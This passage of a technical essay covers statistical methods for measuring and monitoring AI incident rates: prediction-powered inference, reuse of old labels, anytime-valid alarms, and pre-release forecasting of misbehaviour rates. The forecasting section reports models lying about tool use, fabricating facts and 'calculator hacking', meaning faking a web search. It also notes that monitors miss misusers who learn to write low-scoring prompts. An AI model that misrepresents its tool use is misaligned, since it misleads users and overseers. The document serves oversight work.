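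Old labels are much safer for planning an audit than for correcting its result. *Active Multiple-Prediction-Powered Inference* (Brawand et al., 2026) presents a method that uses a separate set of labelled data to learn which classifiers to run on each item and how often to have people label items like it. In one simulation, Brawand and colleagues made that set increasingly unlike the population they were measuring, but still drew new labels from the population for the estimate. Coverage stayed between 87.5% and 92.5%, close to the 90% target. The intervals widened noticeably only at the largest mismatch, by about 20% to 30%.

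They also tested shifts in hospital, income and bank-marketing data. Retuning the method on 125 new labels gave narrower intervals than keeping the tuning from 500 old labels in only three of nine cases. A developer can therefore keep last year's strata, sampling probabilities and weights for a while, since poor tuning only widens the interval, but it needs a new estimate of the average error.

Pinterest does reuse old labels for the estimate itself, because it runs hundreds of experiments at once and can't label new content for each. Xu, Paek and colleagues (2026), in *Surrogate-Based Prevalence Measurement for Large-Scale A/B Testing*, describe how it divides a model's scores into ten bands and estimates, from one labelled sample, what share of views in each band goes to the target content. For a new experiment, it needs only the log:

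estimated share = Σ (share of views in the band) × (labelled share for the band)

In one experiment, Pinterest filtered out content with high scores in two categories. Xu and colleagues compared the reused labels with new ones from a language model. (They altered the published figures for confidentiality.)

| Category | Fall according to new labels | Fall according to reused labels |
|---|---|---|
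| First | 19.4% | 26.3% |
| Second | 23% | 35.7% |

Both methods found a significant fall, but the reused labels made the filters look more effective than the new labels did. For the second category after filtering, the reused-label estimate of 0.87% is below the 95% interval from new labels, 0.91% to 1.11%, although Xu and colleagues state that all the reused-label estimates lie within those intervals. Sampling error may explain some of the gap, since the two estimates' intervals overlap.

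When Pinterest redesigned a menu icon, which should have made no difference to the results, neither method found a significant change. In another experiment, the reused labels showed a small but consistent daily fall, averaging 0.16 points. One set of new labels was too imprecise to confirm it. Errors in the old labels affect both groups, so they partly cancel in the difference. But the significance test treats the labelled shares as exact, and it can't detect that one of them is out of date.

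An incident rate has no comparison group to cancel such errors. With two bands, flagged and unflagged, Pinterest's formula is equivalent to using the old best weight from the first table, and it gives 0.123% when the true rate has doubled to 0.20%. The formula works when conversations move between bands, but not when the share of incidents within a band changes, as it would if misusers learned to write prompts that score low.

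### Bounds that hold however often you check

A developer who samples weekly will also want to check the results weekly. If each test has a 5% chance of a false alarm, the chance of at least one false alarm in 13 independent tests is 49%. An *anytime-valid* bound avoids this problem because its stated error probability covers all the developer's checks combined, however many there are. The betting-based intervals are anytime-valid because their limit on the chance of ever reaching $20 applies no matter how often anyone checks the balance.

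Zhang, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts*, combine this kind of bound with PPI. Their method monitors a model's average error, but any loss between 0 and 1 will do, including whether a conversation is an incident. For an incident rate, it works like this:

1. Before monitoring begins, the developer labels a sample from a normal period and computes an upper limit U₀ on the normal rate.
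2. At each step t, people label a few random conversations, and a classifier labels a larger batch. PPI combines the two into an estimate for that step, with a weight on the classifier that depends only on earlier steps.
3. The developer averages the estimates from all steps so far and computes a lower limit Lₜ on the true running average.
4. It raises an alarm if Lₜ > U₀ + ε, where ε is the increase it is willing to tolerate.

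The margin between the running average and its lower limit depends on how much each new estimate differs from the average of the earlier ones, so a more accurate classifier usually gives a tighter limit. Write δ₀ for the chance that U₀ is too low and δ₁ for the chance that Lₜ is ever too high. If the true running average never exceeds the normal rate by more than ε, then

P(an alarm is ever raised) ≤ δ₀ + δ₁

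This holds for any sample size and any classifier, however poor, but it requires new human labels at every step. In their experiments, Zhang and colleagues usually set the two chances to 5% and 20%, so the guarantee allows a false alarm in up to a quarter of runs. A regulator would probably want a stricter limit, which would delay alarms.

In their main language-model test, a small model answered questions, and from step 200 the researchers added harder ones that it couldn't answer. At each step, the PPI monitor received one correct label and 15 labels from another model. The running average crossed the permitted limit at step 280. The alarm came at about step 500, a delay of about 220 steps, compared with about 250 for a monitor that used only the correct labels. With GPT-4.1 supplying the extra labels, the alarm came at step 450 on average. In a separate test with no harmful change, the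 false alarm rate stayed below its target throughout.

In an image test with gradually increasing noise, the limit was crossed at step 600. The PPI monitor raised its alarm at about 760 and the labels-only monitor at about 800. A monitor that used no new labels raised no alarm during the test.

These delays would be much longer for rare incidents. Suppose the incident rate doubles from 0.1% to 0.2%, and a statistician who knows this makes the best possible bets against the old rate. Turning $1 into $20 would still take about 8,000 randomly chosen reviews on average, or more than ten weeks at 770 reviews a week. A good classifier and a stratified sample would shorten the wait, but the developer wouldn't get a reliable alarm within days.

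The running average adds its own delay. If the rate is 0.10% for a year and then doubles, the average since the beginning takes another year to reach 0.15%, even with perfect labels. Zhang and colleagues chose the average because they wanted to detect lasting deterioration, and they cite other methods that look for violations at a single moment. A developer could restart the average every quarter, but each restart adds another chance of a false alarm, so the allowed error has to cover all the restarts.

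The guarantee also limits only false alarms, so if the monitor raises no alarm, the rate may be normal or there may be too few labels to detect a rise. A regulator who wants evidence that misuse is rare should ask for an anytime-valid upper bound on the incident rate, which the same techniques can provide.

### Forecasting rates before a model is released

Releasing a new model can suddenly change the incident rate. Williams and colleagues tested whether OpenAI could forecast such changes by simulating a release. They took random ChatGPT conversations with the current model, cut each off after one of the user's messages, and had the new model write the next reply. AI graders labelled these replies for each kind of misbehaviour. After the release, the same graders labelled the new model's real replies so the researchers could compare the two rates.

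The study used about 1.3 million conversations from four models released between August 2025 and March 2026. For the newest, GPT-5.4, the team tracked 20 categories, from hateful content to lying about tool use. The team fixed its final forecasts after the release but before looking at the outcomes. Forecasts for GPT-5.4 and two earlier models were usually within a factor of two to five of the real rate. The table shows four of the GPT-5.4 categories, in cases per 100,000 replies.

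| Category | Previous model | Forecast | Actual rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lying about tools | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 |
| Hate | 17.9 | 25.1 | 39.0 |
| Fabricated facts | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 |
| Calculator hacking | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 |

In "calculator hacking", the model uses its web browser as a calculator while behaving as if it had searched for something. The forecast of its rate was too low by a factor of 21, while assuming no change in the rate would have been off by a factor of only about three.

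The simulation came closer than that simple assumption in 11 of the 20 categories, but its average score was no better, so the results did not support the study's main hypothesis. Many rates had hardly changed between the two models, and in those cases last quarter's rate is a very good forecast. The simulation was more useful for larger changes. It came closer than the old rate in eight of the 11 categories whose rates changed by a factor of at least 1.5, but a developer doesn't know in advance which categories those will be.

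Williams and colleagues also measured how much error came from unrealistic simulation and how much came from changes in what users typed. For the first, they had GPT-5.4 answer prompts from its own real traffic and compared these simulated replies with its real ones. For the second, they compared the simulated replies with GPT-5.4's answers to prompts from the previous model's traffic. The largest errors came mainly from the simulation. If the simulation had been perfectly realistic, the largest error would have been about a factor of 2.5. They suspect that the software they used to generate replies differed too much from the live product, and they have since changed it.

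A factor of 2.5 is still large for an error bound. The researchers also found that the rate for a typical category varied more while one model was in service than from one model to the next, though OpenAI was also changing the models' instructions during those periods. They conclude that using only the most recent conversations might have given better forecasts. Forecasts based on WildChat's conversations from 2023 and 2024 were off by a factor of 2.44 on average, compared with 1.75 for forecasts based on recent traffic.

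Fixed AI graders produced all of these rates, including the "actual" ones. OpenAI had validated the graders earlier, but people did not label a random sample of the replies to correct for the graders' errors. Agreement between forecast and outcome is therefore weaker evidence than it seems. If a grader wrongly marked 30 of every 100,000 harmless replies as misbehaviour, it would produce a rate of about 30 per 100,000 before and after the release, and the forecast would look accurate even if the misbehaviour had disappeared.

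The simulation also can't predict new kinds of misuse by users, because it replays what earlier users typed. It can still reveal new behaviour by the model. An automated search of simulated GPT-5.1 conversations would have found calculator hacking, then a new behaviour, before the model's release. For GPT-5.4, the team searched real conversations and found no new kind of misbehaviour. The aim was to rule out any kind that occurred in more than about 3 of every 100,000 replies, but this assumes that the search finds every kind that appears at least ten times in about 700,000 replies. The only evidence for that assumption comes from one fairly common behaviour.

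A developer can use such forecasts to decide where to assign reviewers after a release, but the rate it reports to a regulator should still come from an audit of the real conversations.

### When the definition changes

New kinds of misuse will sometimes force a developer to change what it counts. Suppose it starts counting fake product reviews as incidents in the third quarter, and the reported rate rises from 0.10% to 0.13%. Readers can't tell from these two figures whether misuse increased.

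The best remedy is for reviewers to label one quarter's sample under both definitions. If 10 of 10,000 randomly chosen conversations meet the old definition and 13 meet the new one, the change in definition adds 0.03 percentage points, with a textbook margin of error of ±0.034. Labelling a separate sample for each definition would give a margin of ±0.094, because the two samples would contain different incidents. Even the smaller margin is slightly larger than the difference, and an exact limit would be better with only three extra incidents. But the developer can report both rates for that quarter, so readers can compare the old-definition rate with earlier figures and the new-definition rate with later ones.

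Reviewers can make this easier by recording why each conversation is an incident. If the labels distinguish investment fraud from fake reviews, the developer can add or remove a category later without anyone rereading the conversations. To add a category that reviewers used to mark as harmless, the developer needs the original conversations, which privacy rules may require it to delete.

Changing the labeller, whether a person or an AI model, requires such an overlap, but changing the classifier does not if every quarter has its own random sample. Williams and colleagues had to recompute some of GPT-5's earlier test results because OpenAI's graders had changed since the company first published them.

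Reviewers' standards can also drift even if the rules stay the same. To check, the developer can mix some of last quarter's conversations into this quarter's without telling the reviewers. If they now confirm only 160 of 200 conversations that last quarter's team called incidents, a 20% fall in the reported rate may be entirely due to the reviewers. The set should also include some conversations labelled harmless, since reviewers may now call some of those incidents. If the developer has to delete old conversations, it can use a permanent set of invented ones instead, though reviewers may learn to recognise them.

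Accurate records also matter. Williams and colleagues found that they had copied the previous model's rate for fabricated facts as 74 per 100,000 instead of 267.7. The mistake had made their forecasts look better compared with the old rates.

When a developer can't label one sample under both definitions, it should start a new series and mark the break. Multiplying all its earlier figures by 1.3 to keep the chart smooth would assume that fake reviews had always been 30% as common as other misuse, including in quarters when nobody counted them.
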